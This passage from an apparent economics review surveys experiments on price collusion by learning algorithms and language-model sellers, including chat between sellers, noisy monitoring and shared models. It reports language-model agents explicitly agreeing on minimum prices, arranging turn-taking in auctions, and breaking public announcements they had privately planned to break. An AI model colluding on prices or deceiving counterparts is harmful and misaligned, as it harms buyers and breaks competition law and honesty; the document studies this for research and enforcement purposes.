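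A 2017 meta-study by Fiala and Suetens found a similar difference across many experiments on oligopoly and on contributions to a public good. People cooperated less when they could see what everyone earned, and tended to cooperate more when they could see what everyone chose. Because the experiments also differed in other ways, this comparison isolates the effect of information less well than one within a single experiment, but it agrees with the three-seller results. A rule that hides rivals' prices and one that hides their profits could therefore have opposite effects on collusion.

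Noisy information has harmed cooperation among people less than a strict reading of the theory might suggest. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had people play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under three kinds of information: exact, noisy but visible to both players, and noisy and private. People sustained cooperation under all three. With private noise they were more lenient than with exact information, tolerating some bad signals before they defected. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, sellers start a price war the first time the price falls below the trigger. Leniency avoids many pointless price wars but gives a cheat more time to profit.

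Experiments on speed support the theory's distinction between exact and noisy information. Friedman and Oprea's players, who saw each other's choices exactly, cooperated more the faster they could react. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo's *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* used a quantity market with noisy prices and varied how long people had to wait before changing their output. In that market, being able to react quickly didn't help people collude. This confirms that noise can cancel the advantage of speed, but it doesn't establish the more extreme prediction that very fast moves make collusion impossible.

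## Price information among AI agents

People use information about rivals' prices mainly to notice price cuts. A learning program also uses market information to find out which prices are profitable. Hiding prices from it therefore makes price cuts harder to punish, which can weaken collusion. But the program may also take much longer to discover that cutting its price is profitable, which can help sustain collusion.

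### A market price that can mislead

*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) studies Q-learning sellers in the kind of market Green and Porter described. Two sellers with no production costs each choose how much to produce. The price is either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus their total output. The one-shot Nash output is 100 each, and the joint-monopoly output is 75 each.

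Each seller sees only last period's market price. If both produce 75, the price is 160 when demand is strong and 140 when it is weak. But the price is also 140 if demand is strong and one seller produces 95, so the other can't tell overproduction from weak demand.

Calzolari and colleagues compared this market with others in which demand was steady or sellers saw each other's output. The table shows the collusion index, averaged over 1,000 pairs in each market.

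| What each seller sees | Steady demand | Two demand levels (290, 310) | Five demand levels (250 to 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' past output | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Past market price only | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With steady demand, sellers colluded slightly more when they saw only the market price than when they saw both outputs. One possible reason is that a table based on the market price has 555 cells, compared with 3,375 for one based on both outputs, so each cell is updated more often. Sellers in the noisy markets had this advantage too. After allowing for it, Calzolari and colleagues estimate that poor information lowers the index by 0.09 with two demand levels. The same calculation gives about 0.18 with five levels, though sellers in those markets also had more outputs to choose from.

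Noise therefore weakened collusion without ending it. The sellers also learned something like Green and Porter's price wars. They remembered only one period, so they couldn't count how long a war had lasted. But on average they responded to a low price by increasing output only enough to let the price recover a little. The higher price led to a smaller increase in the next period, and so on until output was back to normal. Both overproduction and weak demand set off these wars.

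That is the average pattern, but individual pairs learned very different rules. The test for punishment again used a forced deviation, so it is open to the same objection that prices might recover in the same way after any disturbance.

A longer memory didn't help. The index was 0.76 when sellers remembered two periods of prices and 0.65 when they remembered three. In principle, a longer record makes it easier to tell bad luck from cheating, but with three periods the table has about 760,000 cells, and Calzolari and colleagues suspect that its size hinders learning.

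The size of the table may also explain why extra sellers lowered the index less here. It was 0.73 with three sellers and 0.67 with four, while in the 2020 price-setting experiment it fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.56 with four. Sellers in that experiment saw every rival's price, so each new seller multiplied the number of rows in the table. A single market price is one number however many sellers there are. The two markets differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that detailed information can hinder a program that has to learn a separate response to every combination of prices.

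In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), two Q-learning sellers took turns setting prices, so each knew exactly what its rival would charge until the rival's next turn. The sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the list of possible prices was short, they tended to settle on a constant price. As the list got longer, they more often ended up in cycles, undercutting each other until one raised its price and the cycle began again.

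### High prices without seeing the rival

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers that see only their own profit and set prices as if they had no competitor. Each seller uses the *upper confidence bound* rule (UCB), a standard method for choosing among options of unknown value. In its basic form, the rule gives every price a score,

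average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The seller then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried.

In the simulations, each seller's demand was 0.48 minus 0.9 times its own price plus 0.6 times its rival's. Production cost nothing, the competitive price was 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price was 0.80. Random noise raised or lowered profit in each period. The largest noise, up to 10 in either direction, far exceeded the profit of 0.19 that each seller made at the joint-monopoly price. After two million periods, the median price was 0.75 with noise of up to 0.1, 0.64 with noise of up to 1, and 0.47 with noise of up to 10.

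In Harrington's example, two UCB sellers each try both prices once, but in opposite order. Each has then earned 6 from the low price and 1 from the high price, so both choose the low price in period 3, and each earns only 2. Their average for the low price keeps falling while the bonus for the high price grows, and in period 11 both try the high price again. They do so together because they have identical records and follow the same rule. Each earns 4, and neither tries the low price again for roughly 70,000 periods.

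Hansen and colleagues proved that, with two prices and no noise, the sellers' choices match in every period from the third onwards, and the share of periods with the low price shrinks towards zero. Neither seller finds out what it would earn by undercutting a rival that keeps its price unchanged. In their market with many prices, a seller whose rival always matches its price p faces demand of 0.48 − 0.3p, and its best price is 0.80. If the rival stays at 0.40, demand is 0.72 − 0.9p, and the best price is 0.40.

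Noise and random experiments both break the pattern because they give the two sellers different records. When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with a rule that picked a random price in 1 percent of periods, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

Noise can lower prices even when sellers cannot monitor each other, so a fall in price after an experimenter adds noise is weak evidence that the threat of punishment had been keeping prices high. Calzolari and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they also added noise to markets where sellers could see each other's output.

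*Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that this accidental coordination can persist even if UCB sellers break ties at random or in different ways. It depends much more on which learning program the rival uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran markets with identical products for ten million periods. Two UCB sellers ended with a price index of 0.93, but UCB ended at competitive prices against five of the six other learning programs in the study.

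Sellers' estimates can move together even when the sellers experiment randomly and independently and ignore each other's prices. This happens in the spontaneous coupling described earlier, from Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022).

### Learning what other prices would have earned

*Learning to Charge More* recounts a 1974 result by Rothschild that a seller with no rivals may settle on a price that isn't the most profitable one, even if it experiments optimally, because it learns about a price only by charging it.

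Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested how much this matters when sellers compete. In their 2022 study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, some Q-learning sellers updated only the price they had just charged, while others also learned what the other prices would have earned. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* describes their results as evidence that high prices come from updating one price at a time. (Calvano and colleagues, as explained earlier, blame the method of exploration instead.)

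Even partial information of this kind can help. Fish and colleagues note that telling sellers only that demand falls as price rises had a substantial effect in the work by Asker and colleagues. A seller with that information can draw conclusions about prices it hasn't tried. If it sells 10 units at 2.00 and each unit costs it 1.00, it can infer that at 1.90 it would have sold at least 10 and made a profit of at least 9.

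In a market with identical products and known demand, a seller that sees its rival's price can calculate what every other price would have earned. Price information can then speed up competition. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, two programs that made this calculation reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods. If only one of them did, it typically took 50,000 periods, and if neither did, about 600,000. Three pairs stayed above competitive prices. Two were among the seven pairs that included UCB. In the third, only one program made the calculation, and the price index was still 0.46 after ten million periods.

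Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders keep their bids low in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but compete once they are told the lowest bid that would have won. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 bidders this information after every auction, and they still colluded. The study did not test the bidders without this information, so it may have reduced collusion without eliminating it.

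### When one language-model seller cannot see prices

Keppo and colleagues ran the most direct test of price information with language models. They paired two copies of their standard DeepSeek model and gave each its own past prices, sales and profits, but gave only one its rival's prices. Over ten runs, the average price was 1.58 (7 percent above the competitive price), compared with 1.80 (22 percent above) when both sellers had all this information. The price index was 0.23 instead of 0.73.

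The direction of the effect fits the detection formula from the previous section, under which a seller whose rival never notices price cuts has no reason to hold a high price, however patient it is. But even a seller that could not see its rival's price could have noticed a cut, because demand had no noise. If the rival cut its price from 1.60 to 1.55, the sales of a seller charging 1.60 would fall by about 9 percent. A seller that had learned the demand curve could work out its rival's price from its own sales.

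In a typical run, the blind seller didn't use its sales in this way. It wrote early on that it was "opting for a cautious approach by keeping my price unchanged", and stayed at 1.60. The other seller tried 1.65 and got no response. It later tested prices just below 1.60 and settled at 1.55.

The prices in that run look like accidental price leadership. Against a rival that always charges 1.60, the most profitable price is about 1.53, and 1.55 earns almost as much. The blind seller earns about 0.25 per period and its rival about 0.28, compared with 0.22 each under competition. The run's prices are close to the 1.63 and 1.54 calculated earlier for a leader and a follower, so the remaining 7 percent doesn't require a threat of retaliation.

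After one seller lost access to prices, the average price with GPT-5-mini fell from 2.31 to 2.09, or from 57 to 42 percent above the competitive level. Both averages are above the joint-monopoly price of 1.92, so the drop probably raised the sellers' profits. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index would rise from 0.14 to 0.83, but buyers would still be better off because the price is lower.

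Keppo and colleagues also ran both conditions with an instruction to avoid collusion, and the effect reversed. GPT-5-mini sellers that saw each other's prices ended up at 1.04, barely above cost, while pairs in which one seller couldn't see the other's price stayed at 1.44, close to the competitive price. Seeing each other's prices may make it easier for sellers to follow each other up or down, but this explanation is tentative because there were only five runs per condition.

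All of these results concern unequal information, because no condition kept both sellers from seeing each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues take the results as support for enforcement that restricts data sharing between competitors, but a general restriction would put every seller in that untested situation. The UCB sellers charged high prices without seeing their rivals' prices, so programs can do this, though language models might not behave the same way.

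### Noise, summaries and totals in the prompt

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a market with noisy demand. In each period, the appeal of buying nothing randomly rose, fell or stayed the same. They also warned the model in the prompt that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Prices stayed above the competitive level under both prompts, with 21 runs for each.

The noise was mild, moving each seller's sales by at most about 4 percent when both charged 1.80. More importantly, the sellers still saw each other's exact prices, so the noise couldn't hide a price cut. The experiment shows that language models can cope with unpredictable profits, but it doesn't test Green and Porter's problem.

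AI sellers that see each other's exact prices don't always set high prices. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The two sellers in a market usually had similar average prices, which suggests that they followed each other. Under the first prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the joint-monopoly price. Under the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

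The form of the price history an agent receives may matter as much as its content. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model in a market with identical products, where competition should push prices almost down to cost. When the model read the raw history, including its rival's prices, and chose a price every period, pairs of sellers kept prices high. Pairs moved towards the competitive price when the model instead read a summary of how profitable its own prices had been and set probabilities for different prices, which the seller followed for the next 25 periods.

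The missing rival prices may not explain the difference in results, because the two designs also differ in their prompts, in what the model outputs and in how often it decides. Bichler and colleagues also mention that rival prices were visible in some of the setups that became competitive. Their explanation is that a raw price path makes it easy to maintain a shared high price, while a summary of profits leads agents to search for a price and try lower ones after high prices fail.

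Mixed pairs in this study behaved much like Keppo and colleagues' unequal pairs. The seller that saw the raw history set a high price, and the seller that saw summaries but not its rival's prices learned to charge somewhat less. The first seller sometimes cut its price briefly to win back buyers, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost this way, so keeping one seller from seeing its rival's prices doesn't always restore competition.

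Nobody seems to have tested whether language models collude less when they see totals instead of individual figures. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), language models choose how much to produce after seeing the market price, total output and their own profit, but the study has no matching condition in which they see each rival's output. Such a test needs at least three sellers, because with only two, each can subtract its own output from the total to work out the other's.

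The evidence on how the length of history affects collusion is only indirect. Claude Haiku 4.5 colluded far more in Lee's markets, where it saw 20 periods of history, than in Lee and Park's, where it saw one, but those experiments differed in several other ways. There is no comparable evidence on delay or on the list of allowed prices.

### Compared with people

| Finding among people | Q-learning and similar programs | Language models |
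|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can survive noisy information | Confirmed | Untested, because rivals' exact prices stayed visible |
| Collusion is more common when sellers see each rival's choice and not just a total | Confirmed when demand is noisy, contradicted when it is steady | Untested |
| Seeing rivals' profits makes sellers compete harder | Untested | Untested |
| Fast reactions help when information is exact, but not when it is noisy | Untested | Untested |

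An experimenter could test delays on either side of the 17-period limit calculated earlier for two patient sellers, by showing one group of language-model sellers their rivals' prices 5 periods late and another group 25 periods late. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, prices should fall much more in the second group. If the sellers have just stopped adjusting their prices, neither delay should have much effect.

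Imitation is the largest gap between experiments with human sellers and those with AI sellers. People often copy the seller that earned the most, which pushes prices down. A standard Q-learning seller can't do this, because it learns only from its own profit. A language model could, but in the main pricing experiments it never sees what its rivals earned. Garra found sellers tracking each other's prices, which is a different kind of copying because they could do it without knowing whether those prices were profitable.

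Adding each rival's profit to the market history in the prompt would be enough to test whether AI sellers copy the top earner. With two sellers in the standard market, copying would pull prices towards 1.25, while sellers that each maximize their own current profit should stop at 1.47. The test also needs a run of the same model without the profit figures, because GPT-5-mini has priced well below 1.47 for reasons unrelated to imitation.

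## Messages between sellers

In most experiments so far, the sellers could not talk to each other. Competition law targets such talk, but economic theory gives it a smaller role. As Fonseca and Normann explain, no court will enforce a price-fixing agreement, so a seller gains as much from breaking one as from undercutting rivals it has never spoken to.

Messages can still change what a seller expects its rivals to do. The earlier calculation of how sure a seller must be that each rival will hold the high price shows where this should matter most. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, sellers offered identical goods, and after the first 20 periods there was a five-in-six chance of another period. If that chance serves as the discount factor, holding the high price in a market of two is worthwhile when a seller thinks its rival is at least 20 percent likely to hold it too. With four sellers, the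 threshold rises to 78 percent for each rival, and with six, the seller must be certain that every rival will hold the price. With eight, undercutting is more profitable even if the seller has that certainty.

Messages should therefore help collusion most in medium-sized markets. Two sellers need little reassurance that the other will cooperate, while four need a lot, which messages can provide. With eight sellers, each could still have an incentive to cheat even if it fully trusted the others.

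### People with a chat window

Fonseca and Normann's participants had no production costs and sold to 300 simulated buyers, who all bought from the cheapest seller if its price was 100 or less. Each group played 29 periods without communicating, then 24 periods in which its members could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting their prices. There were six groups of each size. The last column of the table shows the gain from messages per seller, calculated by multiplying the gain by 300 buyers and dividing by the number of sellers.

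| Sellers | Market price, silent | Market price, with messages | Gain from messages | Extra profit per seller, per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 | 6,480 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 5,650 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 3,130 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 2,030 |

Prices rose in all 24 groups once people could talk, and they rose most with four sellers. Messages also offset much of the effect of the number of sellers. The price was 88 percent lower with four sellers than with two when they couldn't talk, but only 13 percent lower when they could. Eight sellers did better than the calculation suggests they should, although their prices fell as the experiment went on, averaging 39 in the last five periods, compared with 91 for pairs.

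Fonseca and Normann conclude that medium-sized industries have the most to gain from forming a cartel. This could explain why the cartels that authorities catch are not concentrated in industries with very few firms. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) make the same argument for sellers who choose output, because firms that already earn high profits without talking have less reason to risk it.

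The sellers' combined gain from exchanging messages is largest with four sellers, but each seller's own gain falls steadily as the number of sellers rises, because more of them share the same buyers. If every firm faced the same fine, sellers in two-seller markets would have the strongest reason to communicate. The peak at four is also uncertain, because the difference between two and four sellers is borderline (p = 0.055) and the gains with six and eight sellers are not statistically distinguishable from the gain with two.

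In 14 of the 24 groups of people, everyone charged 100 in the first period with chat, whereas the market price never reached 100 in any period without chat. In five other groups, sellers took turns charging 99 and making all the sales while the others charged 100, and nobody cheated on the rotation.

People also used messages to repair relations after a seller broke an agreement. In 19 cases a seller undercut an agreed price of 100, and in eight of those cases the group kept the price at 99 or above in the next period. In one pair, the cheater apologized and offered to let the other seller undercut next time.

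Threats were rarer and didn't always work. One group of eight kept the price at 100 for twelve periods before a member began to cheat. Another member warned, "this is your last chance before i start hitting 0", but others pleaded against a price war and the cheating spread. By the time two sellers charged zero, it was too late to restore the price, which averaged 38 for the rest of the experiment.

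### How long the effect of a conversation lasts

Fonseca and Normann also ran six groups of four in the opposite order, with chat first and silence afterwards. In the silent part, these groups' prices drifted down over time but still averaged 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Groups that never had chat averaged below 6 in both parts, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

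An experiment with three sellers suggests the opposite. In *How much you talk matters* (Lee, 2020), later published as Lee and Hoffman (2025), the seller with the lowest price won the whole market, and competition had eliminated every group's profits by the end of ten rounds without communication. In the next ten rounds, some groups could text before every round, and others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth. All the groups tried to raise the price, but only those that texted before every round kept the price up.

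Lee's groups needed to keep confirming the price they had agreed on. Perhaps talking in 29 consecutive periods builds a trust that occasional talk cannot, especially among people who have just spent ten rounds undercutting each other.

Evidence from markets where sellers choose output gives less support to the idea that communication helps larger groups most. In *Communication in Cournot competition*, Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014) let students and managers communicate either freely or through a standardized form. Students colluded slightly better with free messages, while managers did about equally well with both. There was more collusion with two sellers than with three, and an earlier version of the study, *Pre-play communication in Cournot competition*, reports that communication also had a larger effect with two. Fonseca and Normann found a larger effect with four sellers than with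 two, but their sellers chose prices rather than output.

Talk doesn't remove the problem of noisy information either. *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (2019) reports that people in the quantity market with noisy prices described earlier colluded more once they could talk. They colluded most often at an intermediate speed, so very fast reactions were still a disadvantage.

### Three language models on six chat schedules

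The closest counterpart with AI sellers is *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026), a dataset with the complete records of a version of the three-seller experiment in which language models replace the people. Its six conditions differ in how often the sellers can chat. In one configuration the sellers are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in the other they are three separate sessions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. There are 20 groups for each combination of condition and configuration, or 240 in total. The number of observations implies 30 rounds per group, ten more than people played.

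The files contain every price, profit and chat message, and each model's one-sentence reason for its price. The dataset's description gives no results, and no paper analysing it seems to have appeared, so a condition-by-condition comparison with people is still to be done.

It would be most useful to check whether prices stay high in the rounds without chat. People needed to talk every round to keep prices high. A language model that can reread the agreement in its prompt might need to talk only once, so the sellers would hold their price even if they chatted only every fifth round. But if the models already keep prices high without any chat, results might hardly differ across the six conditions. The models' stated reasons might help distinguish these cases.

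### Private messages and a public price board

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested groups of three to eight language model agents in a pricing game, both with and without a private channel (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). All the agents had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

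Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the board showed prices, so any collusion in this version was tacit.

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. One agent gave the wholesale cost as 10, so matching at 10.01 would be competition and matching at 15 would not. Anthropic reports neither the price levels nor the results by number of sellers. The experiment shows that groups of language models will readily make price agreements, but not how much the agreements were worth or whether they were harder to keep with eight agents than with three.

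Talking doesn't always lead to cooperation, even among Anthropic's agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Two sellers who talked and earned less

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026), conversation seems to have lowered profits. Neves and Bussmann, who work at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, had pairs of language models set prices in a market where the competitive price is 6 and the joint-monopoly price is 8. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted in English and in Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model. The table compares silent and talking pairs, all with prompts that encouraged them to explore prices actively. The collusion index is calculated from average profits, given that each seller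 earns 3,200 per round at the competitive price and 3,600 at the joint-monopoly price.

| Model and language | Median prices, silent | Median prices, talking | Collusion index, silent | Collusion index, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 0.89 | −1.18 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

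Two of the talking pairs had median prices above 6 but still earned less than competing sellers would, because their prices swung widely. Neves and Bussmann say that talking pairs took about 150 rounds to settle above the competitive price. They interpret the slow start as cautious coordination, but on these figures the coordination did not pay. They present one representative run for each condition, so chance could explain any one row.

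The conversations suggest a reason. The sellers repeatedly brought up collusion and once agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents, but they kept backing away, saying things such as "explicit collusion is off the table" and proposing to explore prices independently first.

Vague talk does little to raise prices among people either. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, found that chat raises prices only when it is very explicit about how the cartel will behave, and that the effect disappears when someone openly distances themselves from the conversation. In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, the possibility of sanctions made people less likely to discuss price fixing openly, and prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. Neves and Bussmann's models were similarly guarded, although nobody in their market could fine them.

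What sellers talk about also matters. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) found that verifiable information raised prices only slightly in a quantity market, while unverifiable messages raised them substantially. A promise about the next price is an unverifiable message. Neves and Bussmann's sellers spent much of their time asking each other for data.

### Scoring the messages in an auction

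Language models are often far less cautious than that. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an auction game with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. In each of eight rounds, every buyer named a bid and every seller named an asking price, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. The players could send messages to anyone or stay silent. Many sellers sent messages proposing minimum prices, and some arranged to take turns.

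OpenAI's o3 model read the records and scored each player's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 75 percent for Grok 4 to 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta, an earlier model from the same company. It was 71 percent for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and 26 percent for DeepSeek V3, which does not. The share was 51 percent for o3 itself and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4. All these models date from 2025.

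The scores are a poor measure of price fixing among sellers. In some runs sellers could message only buyers, not each other, and o3 still gave scores of 9 and 10. One seller received a 10 for telling a buyer which bid would match its low asking price so that the two could "undercut others", but undercutting rivals to win a buyer is competition. The examples also show the same game listed under two different models, so a model's share may partly reflect which models it traded with.

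The prompt may also have encouraged the players. It described each one as purely an "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, which could imply that legality was not the player's concern.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) provides better evidence that messages affect collusion, because it varied whether sellers could communicate. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly, and here too the tendency to collude differed between models.

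A message can reduce a seller's doubt about its rivals only if the seller believes it. In *When Agents Lie*, language models made public announcements before they acted in several repeated games. When a model broke its word, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. The same model could always keep its word in one game and almost never in another. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk, and the resulting differences in payoffs lasted all ten rounds.

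### Can talk make up for extra sellers?

Among human sellers, messages offset most of the effect on collusion of going from two sellers to four, but less of the effect of going to eight. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that varies both the number of AI sellers and their ability to communicate. Anthropic came closest, with groups of three to eight agents that sometimes had a private channel.

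The effect messages could have depends on how the models price without them. The four Claude sellers in Lee's markets already colluded so well that messages could add little. Keppo and colleagues' five DeepSeek sellers never settled on a price, so messages might help them a great deal. Four copies of GPT-5 nano usually priced above the most profitable level, so if they used messages to find that level, they would usually lower their prices, and both they and their buyers would gain.

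The missing experiment is to run Keppo and colleagues' markets of two to five sellers with and without a chat channel at each size. If doubt about rivals, rather than impatience, keeps the price index down in larger markets, chat should bring it close to 1 at every size. If markets of four and five sellers still fall short after the sellers agree on a price, the cause is more likely to be how the model handles several rivals at once.

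A third version should let the sellers exchange messages on an unrelated subject, because any extra text in a prompt can change a model's price. The experimenter could also close the channel halfway through some runs. Fonseca and Normann's groups of four kept their prices high after losing their chat, and a competition authority that shut down a channel between AI sellers would need to know whether prices would fall.

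## Sellers that run the same model or different ones

Messages help sellers collude by reducing each seller's doubt about what the others will do. Sellers that run the same model might get a similar effect without messages. People in Fonseca and Normann's experiment needed a chat window to agree on the same high starting price. In Lee's four-seller markets, the Claude sellers all opened at the same price, and so did the Gemini sellers, before they had any information about their rivals' prices.

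Among human sellers, the closest precedent for running the same model is a pricing service that several competitors use. Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* describes hotels that bought price recommendations and followed them most of the time, though they didn't have to. California recently changed its antitrust law to forbid distributing a common pricing algorithm if the distributor coerces someone into adopting its prices. But firms that subscribe to the same general-purpose model may end up with similar prices without any coercion.

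Shared habits change the earlier calculation of how sure a seller must be of its rivals, which assumed that each rival decides independently. With five sellers of identical goods and a discount factor of 0.95, a seller should hold the high price only if it thinks each rival is at least 58 percent likely to hold it too. Suppose instead that the four rivals run copies of one model and always make the same choice. All four hold the price with probability q, and otherwise all four cut it. Holding is then at least as good as cutting when

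q/(1 − δ) ≥ Nq + (1 − q)

With N = 5, q must be at least 1/16, or about 6 percent, barely more than the 5 percent for a single rival. If the rivals are two pairs of copies, the minimum is 28 percent.

Running the same model doesn't make undercutting less tempting, because each firm still keeps its own profit. The critical discount factor for five sellers of identical goods remains 0.80. Copies of a model also behave less alike than the calculation assumes. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites evidence that models from the same family more often make the same choice when they cannot communicate, but this varies by model. The opening prices of Lee's GPT sellers averaged 1.87, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

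### Two sellers who take the same advice

A shared model could also push prices up through retraining. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies two firms that get their prices from one model. Each firm earns 2r if both charge the high price, where r is between 1 and 2, and 2 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 2 + r and the other earns r. As in Harrington's example, a firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

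The model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode. Each firm's recommendation separately has probability ρ of matching that mode. Cao and Hu call ρ *output fidelity*. From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both firms' results. If firms have earned more on average from high-price recommendations than from low-price ones, the high-price mode becomes more likely.

Take r = 1.5 and suppose that the two modes are equally likely. At a fidelity of 0.9, a firm that receives the high recommendation earns 2.73 on average, and one that receives the low recommendation earns 2.27. The high price looks better because the other firm has received the same advice 82 percent of the time. At a fidelity of 0.7, the advice matches only 58 percent of the time, the averages are 2.37 and 2.63, and retraining pushes prices down. High prices can survive retraining only if fidelity is above

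ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r)/r))/2

which is 0.79 in this example. Above the threshold, the result depends on where the model starts. At a fidelity of 0.9, a model that starts with more than an 8 percent chance of being in the high-price mode ends up with a 92 percent chance. If it starts below that, it ends up recommending the low price. Firms that reduce the randomness of a model's output to get consistent prices raise its fidelity, so Cao and Hu warn that this sensible-looking precaution can lead to collusion.

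No firm threatens another in this theory. The provider's mistake resembles that of the UCB sellers, which never learned what undercutting would earn because their prices moved together. A provider could avoid it by using only the periods when the two firms received different advice, since the low price earned 3.5 in those periods and the high price earned 1.5. The theory also requires providers to train their models on something close to their customers' profits. Cao and Hu note that providers collect user data and that firms' continued use of a recommendation may signal success, but this is weaker evidence than profit figures. None of the language-model pricing experiments described so far retrained the model during a run, so something else must explain their high prices.

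The revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, adds that using different AI providers should push the market towards competition. But models from different providers may still be alike. The first version notes that they learn from overlapping public texts and that developers often train smaller models to imitate leading ones. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also finds, in theory, that consumers lose when firms' predictions are more closely correlated. When consumers are sensitive to price, firms may have reason to accept less accurate predictions to coordinate better.

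### Why differences could hurt collusion or help it

In the standard argument, differences between firms make collusion harder. For example, if buyers purchase 10 − p units at price p, a firm with a unit cost of 2 would like everyone to charge 6, while a firm with a unit cost of 4 would prefer 7. Even sellers with equal costs have to find a common price without talking and predict how rivals will react to a change. Lee expected both tasks to be easier for sellers that share a decision rule.

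The theory of *price leadership*, in which one seller sets a high price and the others price slightly below it, gives a reason to expect the opposite. At the prices calculated earlier for two sellers, the leader charges 1.63 and earns 0.237, while the follower charges 1.54 and earns 0.291. Both earn more than the 0.223 they would each earn under competition, but each would rather be the follower. If the sellers have different habits, the difference can determine which one leads.

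### Four models in the same market

Lee tested these ideas with the four inexpensive models whose one-model markets appear earlier. Six of the mixed markets had two sellers running one model and two running another. In a seventh, every seller ran a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times. The table compares these mixed markets with the average of the one-model markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Price, mixed | Price, one-model average | Collusion index, mixed | Collusion index, one-model average | Runs that settled |
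|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

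The collusion index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the one-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee concludes that mixing models does not reduce collusion by itself and that the result depends on which models are present. Pairs with Gemini had a higher index than expected from their one-model markets, and pairs with Claude but not Gemini had a lower one. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the seven differences is significant in Lee's main test, although the drop in the market with all four models is significant in a second test. The difference for Gemini and GPT is especially unreliable because it was negative in the first ten runs and positive in the other ten.

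Lee attributes the pattern to where prices start and when they stop changing. Gemini sellers start at 3.00, come down over about 30 periods and then mostly stop responding to their rivals, so the market price tends to settle fairly high. Claude sellers start lower, and DeepSeek sellers pull the price down further because early on they respond to nearly two thirds of new undercuts by cutting their own prices.

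The average price in the table, however, was lower in every mixed market than in the corresponding one-model markets, including those with Gemini. The collusion index could still rise because a partner that brings prices down towards the joint-monopoly price of 2.05 raises the sellers' profits. Gemini sellers on their own sometimes got stuck far above that price, but this happened in only one of the 20 runs with Gemini and Claude.

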